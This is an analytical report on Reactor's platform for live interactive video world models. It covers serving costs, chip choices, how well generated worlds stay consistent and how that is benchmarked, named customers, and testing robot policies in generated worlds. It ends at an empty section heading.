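| Users per session | Helios sessions | Generation per hour | Delivery per hour | Cost per user per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | $6,120 | Included | $6.12 |
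| 10 | 100 | $612 | $120 | $0.73 |
| 100 | 10 | $61.20 | $120 | $0.18 |
| 1,000 | 1 | $6.12 | $120 | $0.13 |

The table leaves out the small charge for sending each stream to Cloudflare. Its figures are based on the assumption that Reactor charges nothing extra for delivery to a single user, since Reactor's billing page lists no fee for this.

Small groups account for most of the saving. Putting users in groups of ten cuts the bill by 88 per cent, while going from groups of 100 to a single audience of 1,000 saves only another five cents per person. A developer can therefore make a live story far cheaper by letting a group of friends share it, without needing a broadcast-sized audience. Users who share a video give up individual control, which works for voting on the next scene but not for a game in which each player walks in a different direction.

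### Sharing a chip

Separate sessions could also share one GPU if the model runs faster than playback requires. Helios isn't fast enough for this on an H100, where two sessions taking turns would each get fewer than ten frames per second.

A smaller model on a newer chip can generate video faster than it plays. Single-camera OmniDreams, Nvidia's driving simulator, makes 68 frames per second on one GB300 and needs 30 for normal playback. Two sessions could in principle share the chip, which would halve the hardware cost of each. However, a user's command might then have to wait for the other session's chunk, which takes 118 milliseconds to compute. Each session also needs memory for its own scene.

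If Reactor later fits several sessions on one chip, its own costs will fall, but customers will benefit only if it lowers the rate.

A faster response also reduces the savings. On the same H100, the Self Forcing version with smaller chunks responds sooner but makes only about half as many frames per second, so each frame costs almost twice as much.

### Where Reactor gets its chips

In May Reactor advertised "1,000s of GPUs, on demand". By October it had secured hundreds of top-tier Nvidia chips through AWS and Nebius, according to Nexithon Technologies, with machines running or planned in the United States, Europe, Japan and Korea. Both figures may be right, because "on demand" can include chips Reactor would rent from a cloud company when customers need them. But if each session needs its own GPU, a few hundred secured chips can't serve 1,000 Helios users at once.

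If the October investment was about $15 million, Reactor could spend all of it to rent around 350 H100s for a year at Oxen.ai's price.

Reactor also runs models on Trainium, an AI chip that Amazon designs and rents out through AWS. Schmidtchen, Reactor's technology chief, discussed it with Amazon's science blog about ten days before the October funding announcement. Nexithon quotes Schmidtchen as saying that efficiency depends on "how you schedule the inference on the given chip, in our case Trainium". Schmidtchen was stressing scheduling and gave Trainium as the chip Reactor was working with. Nexithon's summary overstates this by presenting it as naming Trainium "the deciding chip".

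Scheduling means deciding which part of a chip does which work, and when. A live model has to remove noise from the next chunk, update its stored results and decode the finished pictures. Reactor pays for the chip's time even when its arithmetic units sit idle waiting for data from memory.

Trainium3, the current version, has 144 gigabytes of fast memory and can read 4.9 terabytes from it per second. A 14-billion-parameter model takes up 28 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so reading all of it once takes at least 5.7 milliseconds. For a model that made one frame per pass at 60 frames per second, that would be about a third of the time available for each frame. Helios makes 33 frames at a time and reads its parameters far fewer times per frame, so its speed depends more on how fast the chip does arithmetic. A schedule that works well for one model may therefore leave much of the chip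 unused when running another.

### Decart's results on Trainium

The best-known claim for live video on Trainium comes from Decart, which makes real-time video models and competes with Reactor. AWS quotes Decart's chief executive, Dean Leitersdorf, on its page of Trainium customers. He says "early testing" showed up to four times the frame throughput and twice the cost efficiency of "top GPUs", with latency reduced from 40 milliseconds to 10.

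AWS doesn't identify those GPUs, so they could have been Nvidia's newest chips or an older generation. According to GeekRadar's *Why Amazon wants Decart’s software for Trainium, in milliseconds* (2026), Decart also gave too little information about resolution, batching (how many pieces of work the chip handles together) and picture quality for anyone to repeat the comparison. GeekRadar adds that the 10 milliseconds cover only the processing of a frame, not the user's full wait.

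Amazon strengthened the claim when it announced that Trainium3 was generally available. It wrote that Decart was achieving "4x faster frame generation at half the cost of GPUs", dropping "up to" and "early testing". A reader could take this to mean four times as many frames for half the money, or one-eighth the cost per frame. Leitersdorf's figures imply half the cost per frame, so a Trainium system that produced four times the frames would cost about twice as much per hour as the GPUs in the comparison.

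A twofold saving would still matter to Reactor, cutting the hardware cost of an hour of Helios from $4.87 to about $2.44 if Oxen.ai's price is a fair guide and Helios ran as well on Trainium as Decart's models did. Decart tuned its software for its own models, so Reactor would have to do similar work for each model in its growing catalogue.

On 23 November 2026, Amazon agreed to buy Decart's optimisation software and hire its three founders and a team of researchers and engineers. Peddie (2026), in *Amazon buys Decart to tune Trainium*, puts the price at $7.5 billion and notes that the deal still needs regulatory approval. The software also works on Nvidia GPUs and Google's TPUs. If Amazon offers it to AWS customers, Reactor could serve its models more cheaply, but so could anyone else on AWS. That matters because making live models run faster and more cheaply is a large part of what Reactor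 sells.

### Other evidence on Trainium

Outside tests suggest that Trainium can compete with Nvidia's chips, but none measured live video. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) found that Trainium3 matched or beat Nvidia's GB300 in the cost of producing text with language models. That comparison counted the full cost of owning and running the hardware, which may differ from what AWS charges Reactor. The result also may not apply to video, because a language model produces its output a small piece at a time, while a video model processes thousands of tokens in each pass.

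In *Taking Trainium3 to the Track*, David Corvoysier (2026), an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face, used half of a Trainium3 machine to run LTX-2.5, a Lightricks model that generates video and sound together. Once loaded, the model took 22 to 23 seconds to generate a 10-second clip, which it returned all at once. Corvoysier did this in the last five days of a month's access to the machine, so further tuning might make it considerably faster.

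Amazon also says that Odyssey, a company that develops world models, used 80 per cent of Trainium3's theoretical computing capacity during training. Amazon gives 40 to 50 per cent as a good result for the industry and concludes that Odyssey gets nearly twice the useful computing per dollar. But these percentages compare each chip with its own maximum, so they can't show which chip is cheaper to use without each one's price and maximum speed. The gap can also be smaller than Amazon suggests, as OpenDreamer's team reached 57 to 58 per cent on an Nvidia B200. The Odyssey and OpenDreamer figures are both for training, which can run for days without waiting for a user.

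### Does Nvidia's investment settle the choice of chip?

Nvidia's investment came with no announced supply contract, and Reactor has not publicly committed to using only Nvidia chips. But Reactor has promised results on Nvidia hardware, which suggests that it will keep using those chips and tuning for them.

An investment from Nvidia may not tie a startup to Nvidia's chips, as Odyssey's funding shows. Nvidia's venture arm backed the company early in 2026. In June Odyssey raised $310 million in a round that included Amazon, and according to Nexithon it chose AWS as its preferred cloud and Amazon's Trainium as its chip. Nexithon writes that Nvidia stayed out of that round, but The Irish Times' *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (2026) lists Nvidia's investment arm among the participants, alongside that of rival AMD. If the newspaper is right, Nvidia invested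 again in the round that brought in Amazon and its competing chip.

Reactor can profit from keeping both options open because it charges customers by the model and the seconds used. It can move a model to whichever chip runs it more cheaply and keep the difference, provided the video looks the same and responds as quickly.

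## Do generated worlds stay consistent over time?

Many generated worlds stay recognisable for up to a minute, but none of the 12 models in *WorldRoamBench* was reliable in every respect. They fail in three main ways: the picture can degrade, places can change when the view returns to them, and objects can break the rules of the scene.

### Drift, forgetting and broken rules

Drift is the gradual decay of the picture as a model's own errors build up. *WorldFoundry* (2026), a paper on shared software for world models, describes Matrix-Game 2.0 as quick to follow movement commands but prone to drift on long runs. In the first-person tests of *WorldRoamBench*, this model's worst three seconds scored on average 32 per cent lower for visual appeal than its best three. Some models collapse partway through and then partly recover, so comparing the first and last frames can miss the problem.

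A generated world can be inconsistent over time even when every frame looks good. Oasis, a 2024 imitation of *Minecraft* by Decart and the chip company Etched, generated each frame from the one before. Willison (2024) noted that a player who looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground would find a new world afterwards. A frame full of sky doesn't show the landscape, so the model had to generate a new one.

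A generated world breaks its own rules when an object vanishes, appears from nowhere or responds wrongly to an action. In one *WorldRoamBench* example, the movement follows the direction the user chose but passes through a solid obstacle. A conventional game engine stores the position of each wall and whether each door is locked, while a video model has to infer this from earlier frames.

Some errors fit more than one category. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) collects viewers' comments on Google DeepMind's footage of Genie 4, the successor to Genie 3. Viewers reported a second castle appearing as the camera moved, a square tower becoming round within about 11 seconds, and a motorcyclist gaining a helmet although the prompt specified none. These reports give testers specific errors to check for, but viewers picked them out of promotional clips, so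 they can't show how often such errors occur.

### An endless stream with a short memory

A model can keep generating as long as the GPU runs, but it can only draw on the frames in its context. In his talk for Reactor, Ahres called the stream infinite but said it is hard to keep enough context to preserve a world.

The length of video that a context holds is

seconds = latent frames × pictures per latent frame ÷ pictures per second

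The 20 latent frames in Helios's history cover 20 × 4 ÷ 24, or about 3.3 seconds, at 24 pictures per second. The two kept in full detail cover a third of a second. In a 20-minute session, Helios would generate 28,800 pictures at this rate, and by the end it would be working from the last 0.3 per cent of them, plus the first frame.

A longer context needs more memory and more computation. LingBot-World makes 12 pictures per chunk at 16 per second, so each chunk lasts 0.75 seconds and a minute takes 80 chunks. If the model kept every chunk, it would have to compare each new one with 80 earlier ones after one minute and 160 after two. *ReWorld* (2026), which describes an interactive model with a long memory, reports that keeping the full history exhausted the GPU's memory on 64-second runs.

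### Four ways to remember more

The simplest remedy combines a sliding window of recent frames with a few fixed anchor frames from the start of the session. Nvidia's interactive server for LingBot-World does this. The anchors help limit drift by preserving the scene's original look, as the saved first frame does in Helios. They help much less with forgetting, because they contain nothing the user discovered later.

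*Advancing Open-source World Models* has the most striking examples of memory based on context alone. In Robbyant's samples, LingBot-World redraws Stonehenge correctly after up to 60 seconds out of view. A distant bridge looks closer when the camera moves forward and then turns back to it, and a car that left the frame reappears further along the road. Another sample runs for ten minutes without obvious decay. But Robbyant gives no failure rate for these examples, and the paper doesn't specify whether the slow or the live version produced the Stonehenge clip. The slow version was trained on clips of up to 60 seconds and can attend to a whole minute at once, while the live version was trained with a rolling cache. Robbyant also lists unstable memory and drift among the model's limitations.

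Helios uses compressed history, which stores older frames in less detail so that the same memory covers a longer period. It narrowly outscored other live models on videos of up to a minute at 24 frames per second. Those scores measure the quality of a continuous video and don't test whether a place looks the same on a second visit. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026), a review of how world models store information, warns that compression can lose detail. A model might retain the red shops on the left side of a street but lose what was in their windows.

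Retrieval by camera position stores selected views outside the model's immediate context, along with the camera's position and direction for each. When the user turns back, the program finds the stored views that cover the same area and gives them to the model, which redraws the place from them. The context can stay the same size however long the session lasts.

*ReWorld* uses this method, with stored landmarks indexed by camera position. Its developers trained it on paths that go out and return the same way, to teach it to use old views. They also put eight sources of training video on one physical scale, so that a key press moves the camera the same distance in each. This matters because a model that misjudges the camera's position will fetch the wrong view. In 64-second tests, the camera travelled out and back, and the model redrew the starting view from a cache of only 12 chunks, long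 after a plain sliding window had discarded it. Returning to something first seen halfway through would be a harder test, since a fixed anchor frame would also have preserved the starting view.

*Alaya-EVOKE* (2026) takes a similar approach. It keeps a "world state bank" of limited size outside the video model and indexes it by camera position, so the video model no longer has to preserve the whole world while also responding quickly.

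A program can go further by building an explicit 3D map from earlier frames, made of points or surfaces with fixed positions in space. It draws a rough view of the map from the user's new position, and the video model fills in the rest. A wall in the map stays in place even if the user is away for an hour, but the map has to be updated whenever something in the world moves. The review describes spatial memory as brittle when the viewpoint or the scene changes.

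Robbyant has shown that generated video can provide the data for such a map. It used separate 3D reconstruction software to turn LingBot-World's videos into point clouds of indoor, outdoor and science-fiction scenes. The point clouds look coherent, but Robbyant published no error measurements for them, and LingBot-World does not use them as memory. This is weaker evidence of consistency than *ReWorld*'s return test, because a model can generate one consistent pass through a room and still change the room on the next visit.

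Retrieval and maps can also preserve things the user has since changed. If a user burns down a house, walks away and returns, a program that retrieves a view from before the fire may show the house intact. *WorldFoundry* therefore recommends testing a model's memory of how a scene looked separately from its memory of what the user changed.

### Genie 3 and what came after

*Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025), Google DeepMind's August 2025 announcement of the model of the same name, reported that the model's worlds remained largely consistent for several minutes, with a visual memory reaching back as far as one minute. In its example, the trees beside a Greek temple look the same at 0, 20 and 40 seconds, despite going in and out of view. The model does this without an explicit 3D map. DeepMind argues that generating each frame from the description and the user's actions makes the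 worlds richer and more dynamic than 3D methods do. However, the model must search what it has already generated several times a second, and its errors accumulate.

These two durations describe different abilities. A forest can keep looking like the same forest for several minutes even if the tree beside the path changes. Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds*, a later page about the same model, applies the one-minute limit to the user's changes too, and limits continuous interaction to "a few minutes".

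According to TechSpot, Google said at the 2026 Game Developers Conference that the first release of Genie 3 had kept a 3D world consistent for only a few seconds, and that the current version managed around a minute. This is shorter than the "several minutes" in the announcement, perhaps because Google was using a stricter definition of consistency. Ahres also recalled Genie 3 demonstrations in which a character looked back and the earlier surroundings had changed.

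Google DeepMind's Genie 4, launched on 27 October 2026, still supports only short sessions. DeepMind's *Genie 4* page gives the limit as "around a minute of continuous interaction". 虎嗅网's *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026), citing The Verge, reports coherent scenes of up to two minutes, twice as long as in the trial version of Genie 3. DeepMind's figure is the safer one for anyone planning a product. The company also warns that details and objects can drift, especially in long sessions, after several complex prompts, or as the user moves around.

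Robbyant makes a much bolder claim for LingBot-World 2.0, which Gao and colleagues describe as having an "unbounded interaction horizon" with consistent output quality. In *WorldRoamBench*, the model scored 90.4 for following movement commands on both short and long runs. But its visual score fell from 72.4 on runs of up to 15 seconds to 64.1 on runs of 30 to 60 seconds. Part of this fall comes from the scoring method, because a longer video has more chances to contain an unusually good or bad moment. Even so, the results give little support for the claim of consistent quality.

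### What VBench can and cannot measure

Robbyant tested the original LingBot-World with VBench, a set of automated video tests also used to evaluate Self Forcing. It generated 100 videos of more than 30 seconds each and compared their scores with those of two other world models, Yume 1.5 and HY-World 1.5.

| VBench measure | LingBot-World | HY-World 1.5 | Yume 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging quality | 0.668 | 0.651 | 0.584 |
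| Aesthetic quality | 0.566 | 0.549 | 0.519 |
| Dynamic degree | 0.886 | 0.722 | 0.761 |
| Motion smoothness | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.971 |
| Temporal flickering (higher is steadier) | 0.965 | 0.977 | 0.955 |
| Overall consistency | 0.218 | 0.202 | 0.199 |

"Overall consistency", in the last row, measures how well the video matches its prompt, not whether a room looks the same when the camera returns. If the prompt asks for a medieval kitchen and the model replaces it with a different one while the camera is turned away, the video still matches the prompt. LingBot-World's clearest lead is in dynamic degree, which rewards movement. None of these measures would show whether the user had walked through a kitchen table. Robbyant chose VBench partly because methods for evaluating world models were still immature.

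### Tests that make the camera turn back

Several 2026 benchmarks send a model away from a place and bring it back. *MIND* (2026) provides 250 videos of more than 40 environments as a reference for such tests. *WorldRoamBench* identifies a weakness in *MIND*'s comparison of matching moments on the outward and return journeys. If the model turns 80 degrees when told to turn 90, the two frames show different places, and the model appears to have forgotten the first place when it actually failed to return to it. *WorldMark* (2026) reduces this problem by pairing frames after equal amounts of movement. It gives the same commands to ten models and separately measures when each response begins, whether it goes in the right direction and whether it continues.

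*WorldRoamBench* has 1,006 tests, each lasting 10 to 60 seconds. To check actions, its software estimates the camera's movement from the generated video and works out which key would have caused it. To check drift, it scores every three-second stretch and calculates

drift = (best score − worst score) ÷ best score

To measure memory, it reconstructs one cloud of 3D points from the outward journey and another from the return. The retention score is the typical spacing between points in the first cloud divided by the average distance from that cloud to the second, with a maximum of 1. If the spacing is 2 centimetres and the distance is 4, retention is 0.5. A matching calculation in the other direction penalises objects that appear only on the return. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, so a model can't make up for losing old objects by adding no new ones.

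These are the first-person results out of 100 for five of the 12 models:

| Model | Actions | Picture | Physics | Memory | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 | 76.3 | 66.2 | 66.7 | 72.1 | 70.3 |
| Lyra 2.0 (Nvidia) | 90.8 | 69.6 | 51.5 | 66.5 | 69.6 |
| Happy Oyster (Alibaba) | 88.2 | 66.5 | 61.4 | 58.0 | 68.5 |
| LingBot-World 2.0 | 90.7 | 68.6 | 43.5 | 52.8 | 63.9 |
| LingBot-World | 90.8 | 69.3 | 31.1 | 43.9 | 58.8 |

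Reactor offers the last three. Its original LingBot model follows movement commands much better than Genie 3 but remembers places much worse. A demonstration in which the user only walks forward would therefore show LingBot at its best. Version 2.0 has better memory and physics, with no noticeable loss of action accuracy.

Memory declines within a minute even in the best models. Genie 3's memory score fell from 80.1 on runs of up to 15 seconds to 61.8 on runs of 30 to 60 seconds. Happy Oyster's fell from 67.1 to 41.3, and HY-World 1.5's from 77.2 to 38.1. HY-World's short-run score was close to Genie 3's, so a 10-second test would not have shown most of the difference between them.

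The physics score combines tests of mechanics, such as collisions and gravity, with tests of light and 3D shape. In first-person mechanics, Genie 3 scored 61.5, Happy Oyster 45.5, and every open model below 8. The closed models' lead is probably real, but its size is uncertain. LingBot-World 2.0, an open model, scored 3.8 in first-person mechanics but 41.0 in third-person, and the two views use different scoring methods. In first person, software judges mechanics from the camera's path, while in third person an AI agent examines the images around the important event. There are also only 93 mechanics tests across both views, and the scores leave out cases where a model didn't move enough to judge.

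Some of the benchmark's developers work for Alibaba, which makes Happy Oyster. The benchmark also uses an Alibaba model, Qwen3-VL-PLUS, for its AI judgments. Happy Oyster didn't rank first in the first-person test, but it did in the third-person test, so results from an unrelated group would be useful.

Other benchmarks focus on physical behaviour. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of the field, describes Physics-IQ, which gives a model the beginning of a real recording and compares the model's continuation with the rest of the recording. PhyWorldBench includes prompts that break the laws of physics, to test whether a model can follow such prompts and remain logical. According to the survey, a picture can resemble the right answer while the state of the world is wrong.

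### Is evaluation still unsolved?

Ahres thinks generated worlds stay consistent over time. When an audience member asked in 2026 how to evaluate visual consistency, he said that fidelity was comparatively easy to assess, but that nobody, including DeepMind, had worked out how to evaluate interactive worlds as a whole. He said current practice relied heavily on people looking at the result. He added that Reactor's research team was working on the problem, but didn't describe its method.

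He was right about the problem as a whole, but the new benchmarks can already replace human judgment for some parts of it. Software can count missed commands and compare a room before and after a turn, hundreds of times under the same conditions. A person watching a few demonstrations would struggle to notice that a model misses individual key presses while staying roughly on course. *WorldRoamBench* found this in Genie 3, which scored 88.8 for its path but only 62.0 for exact responses.

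There is still no standard test for the hardest questions. *WorldRoamBench* stops at 60 seconds, while a Reactor session can last 20 minutes. Its memory tests take the user through open spaces, but don't ask them to move a chair, lock a door or break a window and check later whether the change lasted. Comparing a generated world with one correct video would also penalise other reasonable outcomes, since a horse startled by the user may run left or right. Popular AI suggests repeating simple tests many times, such as placing an object behind a wall, leaving, and checking on return that the same object is still there.

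### What a serving platform can fix

Reactor can reduce drift somewhat through how it runs a model. It can keep the anchor frames in memory, give the model as much context as it was trained to use, and keep numerical precision high enough that small errors don't grow faster. An application can also reset a degrading Helios session and restart from a clean reference image, which loses the scene's history. But a model that degrades its own video every few seconds needs better training, including training to recover from errors in its own output.

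A platform can help more with forgetting because it controls storage. *OpenWorldLib* (2026), a shared code library for world models, includes a memory module that saves images, actions and scene states, retrieves the relevant ones later, and keeps each session's records separate. Reactor now discards a world's state when a session ends, but with a similar module it could let users return the next day. This would work only with models that can use the stored material. Helios has no input for a view of the same street from five minutes ago, so its makers would have to retrain it, as *ReWorld*'s developers did using return journeys.

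Broken rules are the hardest problem for a platform to fix from outside the model. Developers on Reactor already have to add their own rule checks, and they can use ordinary code to track the score or whether a door is open. They can also run a second model as a supervisor. In Genie 4, according to Popular AI, Gemini 3.8 Flash monitors the frames as they arrive, plans the next steps and checks whether they happened. On Reactor, a supervisor for Helios could send a corrective prompt, but Helios would apply it only from the next chunk, after the viewer had seen the mistake. To prevent the user from walking through a wall, either the video model has to keep walls solid or a conventional engine has to control the movement, as it does with Matrix-Game 4.0.

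## What are customers using it for?

Sapphire Ventures, a Reactor investor, has named three companies that use the platform in production: Overworld, Visko and Moonlake. All three make their own interactive models. Reactor also reports active projects or demand from film studios, advertising platforms, streaming services and robotics companies, but has not named any.

| Strength of evidence | Who | Use |
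|---|---|---|
| Named companies in production | Overworld, Visko, Moonlake | Serving their own interactive models |
| Active projects, companies unnamed | Hollywood studios, advertising platforms, streaming services | Not disclosed |
| Customer demand, companies unnamed | Robotics companies | Probably testing robot software |
| Users' projects, developers unnamed | Developers on the platform | Livestreams steered by votes, video editing, medical and cooking simulations |
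| Demonstrations | Reactor | Steering a Helios video, editing a webcam picture |
| Ideas | Reactor | Personalised advertisements, history lessons set in the past |

### Overworld, Visko and Moonlake

According to Nexithon Technologies, Sapphire called Overworld the first paying production customer and described the other two as live in production, so it is unclear whether they pay.

In May, Reactor wrote only that Overworld was using the platform to help develop its world models, so the relationship has probably grown. But Overworld doesn't need a data centre to reach its users. It designed its Waypoint 1.5 models to run on people's own computers, and Overworld's *Waypoint-1.5-1B*, the description of the smallest standard version, lists support for home graphics cards as old as Nvidia's RTX 30 series. In GamesBeat's *Overworld releases AI-based Waypoint 1.5 real-time world simulation system*,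 the company presents running the models locally as a way to make its worlds more responsive. The Decoder's *Overworld's Waypoint 1.5 brings AI-generated 3D worlds to Mac and Windows* reports that people can also try Waypoint in a browser. A hosting service would suit that version because visitors need no graphics card, but it is unclear whether Reactor runs it.

Visko, a 16-person company in California, announced $10 million in early funding on the day it launched its Orbis model (Wheatley, 2026, *After raising $10M in funding, Visko debuts Orbis, its first live model*). Reactor handles the model's distribution (Demaitre, 2026, *Visko launches Orbis live model and closes pre-seed funding round*). Outsiders can check this partnership because TanStack's guide to Reactor lists Orbis. The guide is incomplete and lists no model from Overworld or Moonlake. Visko may pay Reactor for hosting, or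 Reactor may pay Visko a share of what developers spend on Orbis.

Visko says that Orbis reflects a new prompt instantly. Its technical report, *Visko Orbis 1.0* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), gives an average visible response of under one second, with 4K video at 24 frames per second, on the hardware used. The system enlarges the video as it streams, so the model itself does not generate every pixel of the 4K picture. Visko's chief executive, Qing Yin, says that Orbis can run for hours without visible decay. A developer who wanted to run it that long on Reactor would have to ask for more than the default 20-minute session.

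Moonlake, which makes tools for building games, describes its Reverie model as one that game code can control. A designer could have the scenery transform when a boss enters a new phase of a fight, or change a character when the player interacts with it. Moonlake also has an AI agent that builds games, with a waitlist of more than 10,000 people, according to Enterprise AI World's *Moonlake AI Launches Open Beta for Its World Modeling Agent*. It is unclear which of these products runs on Reactor, so the waitlist is weak evidence of how much Reactor's service is used.

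Model makers are a natural first market for Reactor because they have models to serve and may not want to build a streaming network. But how much GPU time they buy depends on how many people use their worlds, and two of the three are young companies looking for users.

### Studios, advertisers and streaming services

The active projects that Reactor described to Shao in October are stronger evidence than the "active customer demand" in the May release. But an active project can be anything from a paid production to one engineer using free credits, and Reactor has not said which it means.

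Ahres, who is in charge of finding customers for Reactor, suggested that studios could use the platform for previsualisation, in which a director tries out the look of a scene before paying for the final version. The director could remove people or change the background in recorded footage or a clip from a batch model.

For advertising, Ahres described inserting a logo into a scene based on the viewer's recent searches, or generating a whole advertisement while the viewer watches. He isn't keen on this but expects it to grow. The obstacle is that brands care about every pixel of their logos, and a video model redraws the logo in each chunk. A developer could avoid the problem by using ordinary software to lay the real logo over the finished video, but the logo would look less like part of the scene.

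As an entertainment example, Ahres compared steerable video with *Bandersnatch*, a Netflix film in which viewers choose what happens next. Netflix had to film every branch in advance, while a live model could follow choices that nobody had planned for. He also mentioned interactive avatars as a possible use for streaming services, but said existing ones often seem strange or unconvincing.

### A livestream steered by votes

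The Reactor users building livestreams steered by votes are unnamed, but the published tools show how such a livestream would work with Helios.

The operator opens a single session, starts it with a prompt such as "A dog in a park", and relays the video to a site such as YouTube or Twitch. Viewers then vote on what happens next. The page for Ahres's talk includes a short program for counting the votes. It counts only each viewer's latest vote and settles ties alphabetically. When voting closes, the operator's software sends the winning text to Helios, announces the result once Helios confirms the change, and opens the next vote.

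The program only counts votes together if their wording matches exactly, so votes for "a dragon arrives" and "the dragon arrives" would be counted separately. A fixed list of choices solves this and lets the operator check each prompt against Reactor's rules beforehand.

Helios's delay of a few seconds hardly matters if each vote lasts 30 seconds, and the operator pays Reactor for only one session.

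On stage, Ahres demonstrated only the steering. He started a video from a picture of a dog, typed "A cat shows up", and a cat appeared while the video continued.

### A live video edit

SANA-Streaming, an Nvidia model on Reactor, edits existing video instead of generating a new scene. Reactor has published a working example that edits webcam video.

The user connects, lets the page use the camera, and types an instruction such as "apply a Van Gogh oil painting style". The page sends the camera's video to the model, which returns an edited version in chunks of 24 frames, one chunk every 1 to 1.5 seconds, or 16 to 24 frames per second. If the user types a different instruction, the edit changes at the next chunk and the video keeps playing. Reactor's sample prompts also list what the model must not change, such as the person's movements and the composition of the shot.

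The same program can edit an uploaded clip of at least 33 frames. It shows the original and edited versions side by side and stops when the clip ends.

The example also works around two faults. Browsers often change a webcam's resolution to suit the connection, and the session crashes if this happens partway through a chunk, so the program tells the browser to reduce the frame rate instead. The model also sometimes rejects valid clips, so the program retries up to twice before showing an error. Ahres said that the editing tools people had built were not yet very good because the models were still limited. These limitations make the technology better suited to experiments and rough drafts than to live broadcasts.

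### Testing a robot in a generated world

Reactor's pitch to robot developers is that they can test a control program in generated video before they try it on a machine.

A robot's control program, or policy, turns what the robot senses into movements. Testing one on real hardware is slow. As World Labs' *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R) as a scalable engine for training and evaluating robot policies* (2026) points out, somebody has to put the objects back after each attempt, recover from failures and maintain the machine. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) writes one decision by the policy as

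aₜ = π(oₜ, sₜ, l)

Here π is the policy, oₜ is what the cameras show at time t, sₜ is the position of the robot's joints, l is the instruction, and aₜ is the movement the policy outputs.

Suppose the instruction is to put a banana in a box. The test runs like this:

1. The tester gives the world model a picture of the robot, the banana and the box.
2. The policy receives the picture and chooses a movement, such as lowering the gripper.
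3. The world model generates what the camera would show after that movement.
4. The policy receives the generated picture and chooses its next movement. The cycle repeats until the attempt ends.
5. A person or an AI model watches the video and decides whether the banana ended up in the box.

The tester repeats this many times and divides the successes by the attempts to get a success rate. To check whether that rate reflects real-world performance, researchers run several policies both in the generated world and on real robots, then calculate the correlation between the two sets of success rates.

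A high correlation doesn't mean the rates match. If three policies succeed 20, 40 and 60 per cent of the time on a real robot, and 40, 60 and 80 per cent of the time in the generated world, the correlation is a perfect 1. The test would identify the best policy but overstate each policy's success rate by 20 percentage points.

### Does this save building scenes by hand?

Taiuti argues that world models could spare developers much of the work of building 3D objects and arranging scenes for conventional simulators. Robohub's *Interactive World Simulator for robot policy training and evaluation* explains that developers often have to specify an object's shape, friction and flexibility by hand for these simulators, and that the simulated object may still not behave like the real one.

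Telexistence, a Japanese company with more than 300 robots in use at convenience-store chains, wanted to test whether a robot could pick up bottles at a checkout but had no simulator for the task, according to AWS's *Bringing a Frontier World Model to the Convenience Store*. Its engineers had to compare the movements the robot's policy predicted with recordings of people operating the robot, which can't show whether the robot would have picked up the bottle.

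But a generated world needs preparation too. *ProWorld* (2026) describes the usual method as starting from a real observation, so someone still has to set up a real scene and photograph it. Taiuti's version starts from a prompt, which would save more work but leave no matching real scene in which to check the results. The world model also has to learn how a particular robot moves. *ProWorld*'s developers trained theirs on demonstrations and recordings of policies at work, but they still used a conventional simulator to add failed attempts.

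The comparison with hand-built scenes is also becoming less relevant, because software can now generate 3D scenes. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes GRAIL, an Nvidia research project that produces simulator-ready 3D objects and scenes.

### How well do generated tests predict real performance?

In an early study, *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) found that their model ranked policies in the same order as real tests did. The model reproduced the robot arm's movements well but had trouble showing realistically what happened when the arm touched an object.

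Four papers from 2026 give more detail. *Persistent Robot World Models*, *ProWorld* and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* made comparisons with real robots, and *DreamTrue* made them with a conventional simulator. Two of the papers report a Spearman correlation, which depends only on the order of the results. The other correlations in the table are ordinary (Pearson) ones.

| Paper | Policies and tasks | Trials | Result |
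|---|---|---|---|
| *Persistent Robot World Models* | 3 policies, 3 tasks | 45 real, 99 generated | Better correlation than an earlier model, but tasks were too easy in both |
| *ProWorld* | 3 policies, 4 tasks | Not listed here | Correlation 0.95, Spearman 0.94 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 policies | 90 sessions for each policy, 540 in all | Correlation 0.983 |
| *DreamTrue* | 4 policies, 3 tasks at 2 levels of difficulty | 240 sequences of movements | Spearman 0.937, average error 7.1 percentage points |

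These correlations are high, but the largest, 0.983, comes from an easier test. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, the world model received the first picture and the policy's whole sequence of movements, and GPT-5 judged the resulting video. The policy never saw a generated picture. In a full test, the policy reacts to the generated pictures, so if the model draws a cup slightly too far to the left, the policy reaches too far to the left, and the error can grow. The correlation is also based on only six policies, so its 95 per cent confidence interval, by the standard approximation, runs from about 0.85 to 0.998.

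The number of real attempts can also be small. *Persistent Robot World Models* used five attempts for each combination of policy and task, so one lucky grasp could change a success rate by 20 percentage points. The paper also measured partial progress, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

The most worrying failure is a false success, in which the robot misses an object and the video shows it picking the object up anyway. *DreamTrue* measured this effect. For its baseline model, the best-fitting line was

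predicted success = 0.919 × actual success + 0.087

A policy that succeeded 10 per cent of the time would therefore appear to succeed about 18 per cent. After further training, the line predicted 9.4 per cent for the same policy, and the average error fell from 12.9 percentage points to 7.1. A likely cause of false successes is that robot recordings mostly show people doing a task correctly, so the model has few failures to learn from. This would explain why *ProWorld* added failed attempts.

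The tests are therefore more useful for choosing between policies than for deciding whether a robot is ready for work. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that success rates in a world model don't always match those on real robots but help to rank policies. Even the ranking may fail for a new kind of policy, which is the kind developers most need to test reliably. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* warns that a world model tuned on familiar policies may be inaccurate for one that gets into unfamiliar situations or benefits from the model's mistakes.

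Robotics companies are nonetheless interested in the method. 1X, which makes humanoid robots, uses its own world model to choose between versions of its control software, and can return to situations where a policy failed. The video company Runway tested eight policies in its world model and compared the results with real-world results. *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation with General World Models* (Chen, Leavitt and colleagues, 2026) calls the method a practical substitute for tests on hardware, though its authors work for Runway. Both companies used their own models, so their work shows a use for world models but not necessarily a need for Reactor.

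### Could a robot developer do this on Reactor today?

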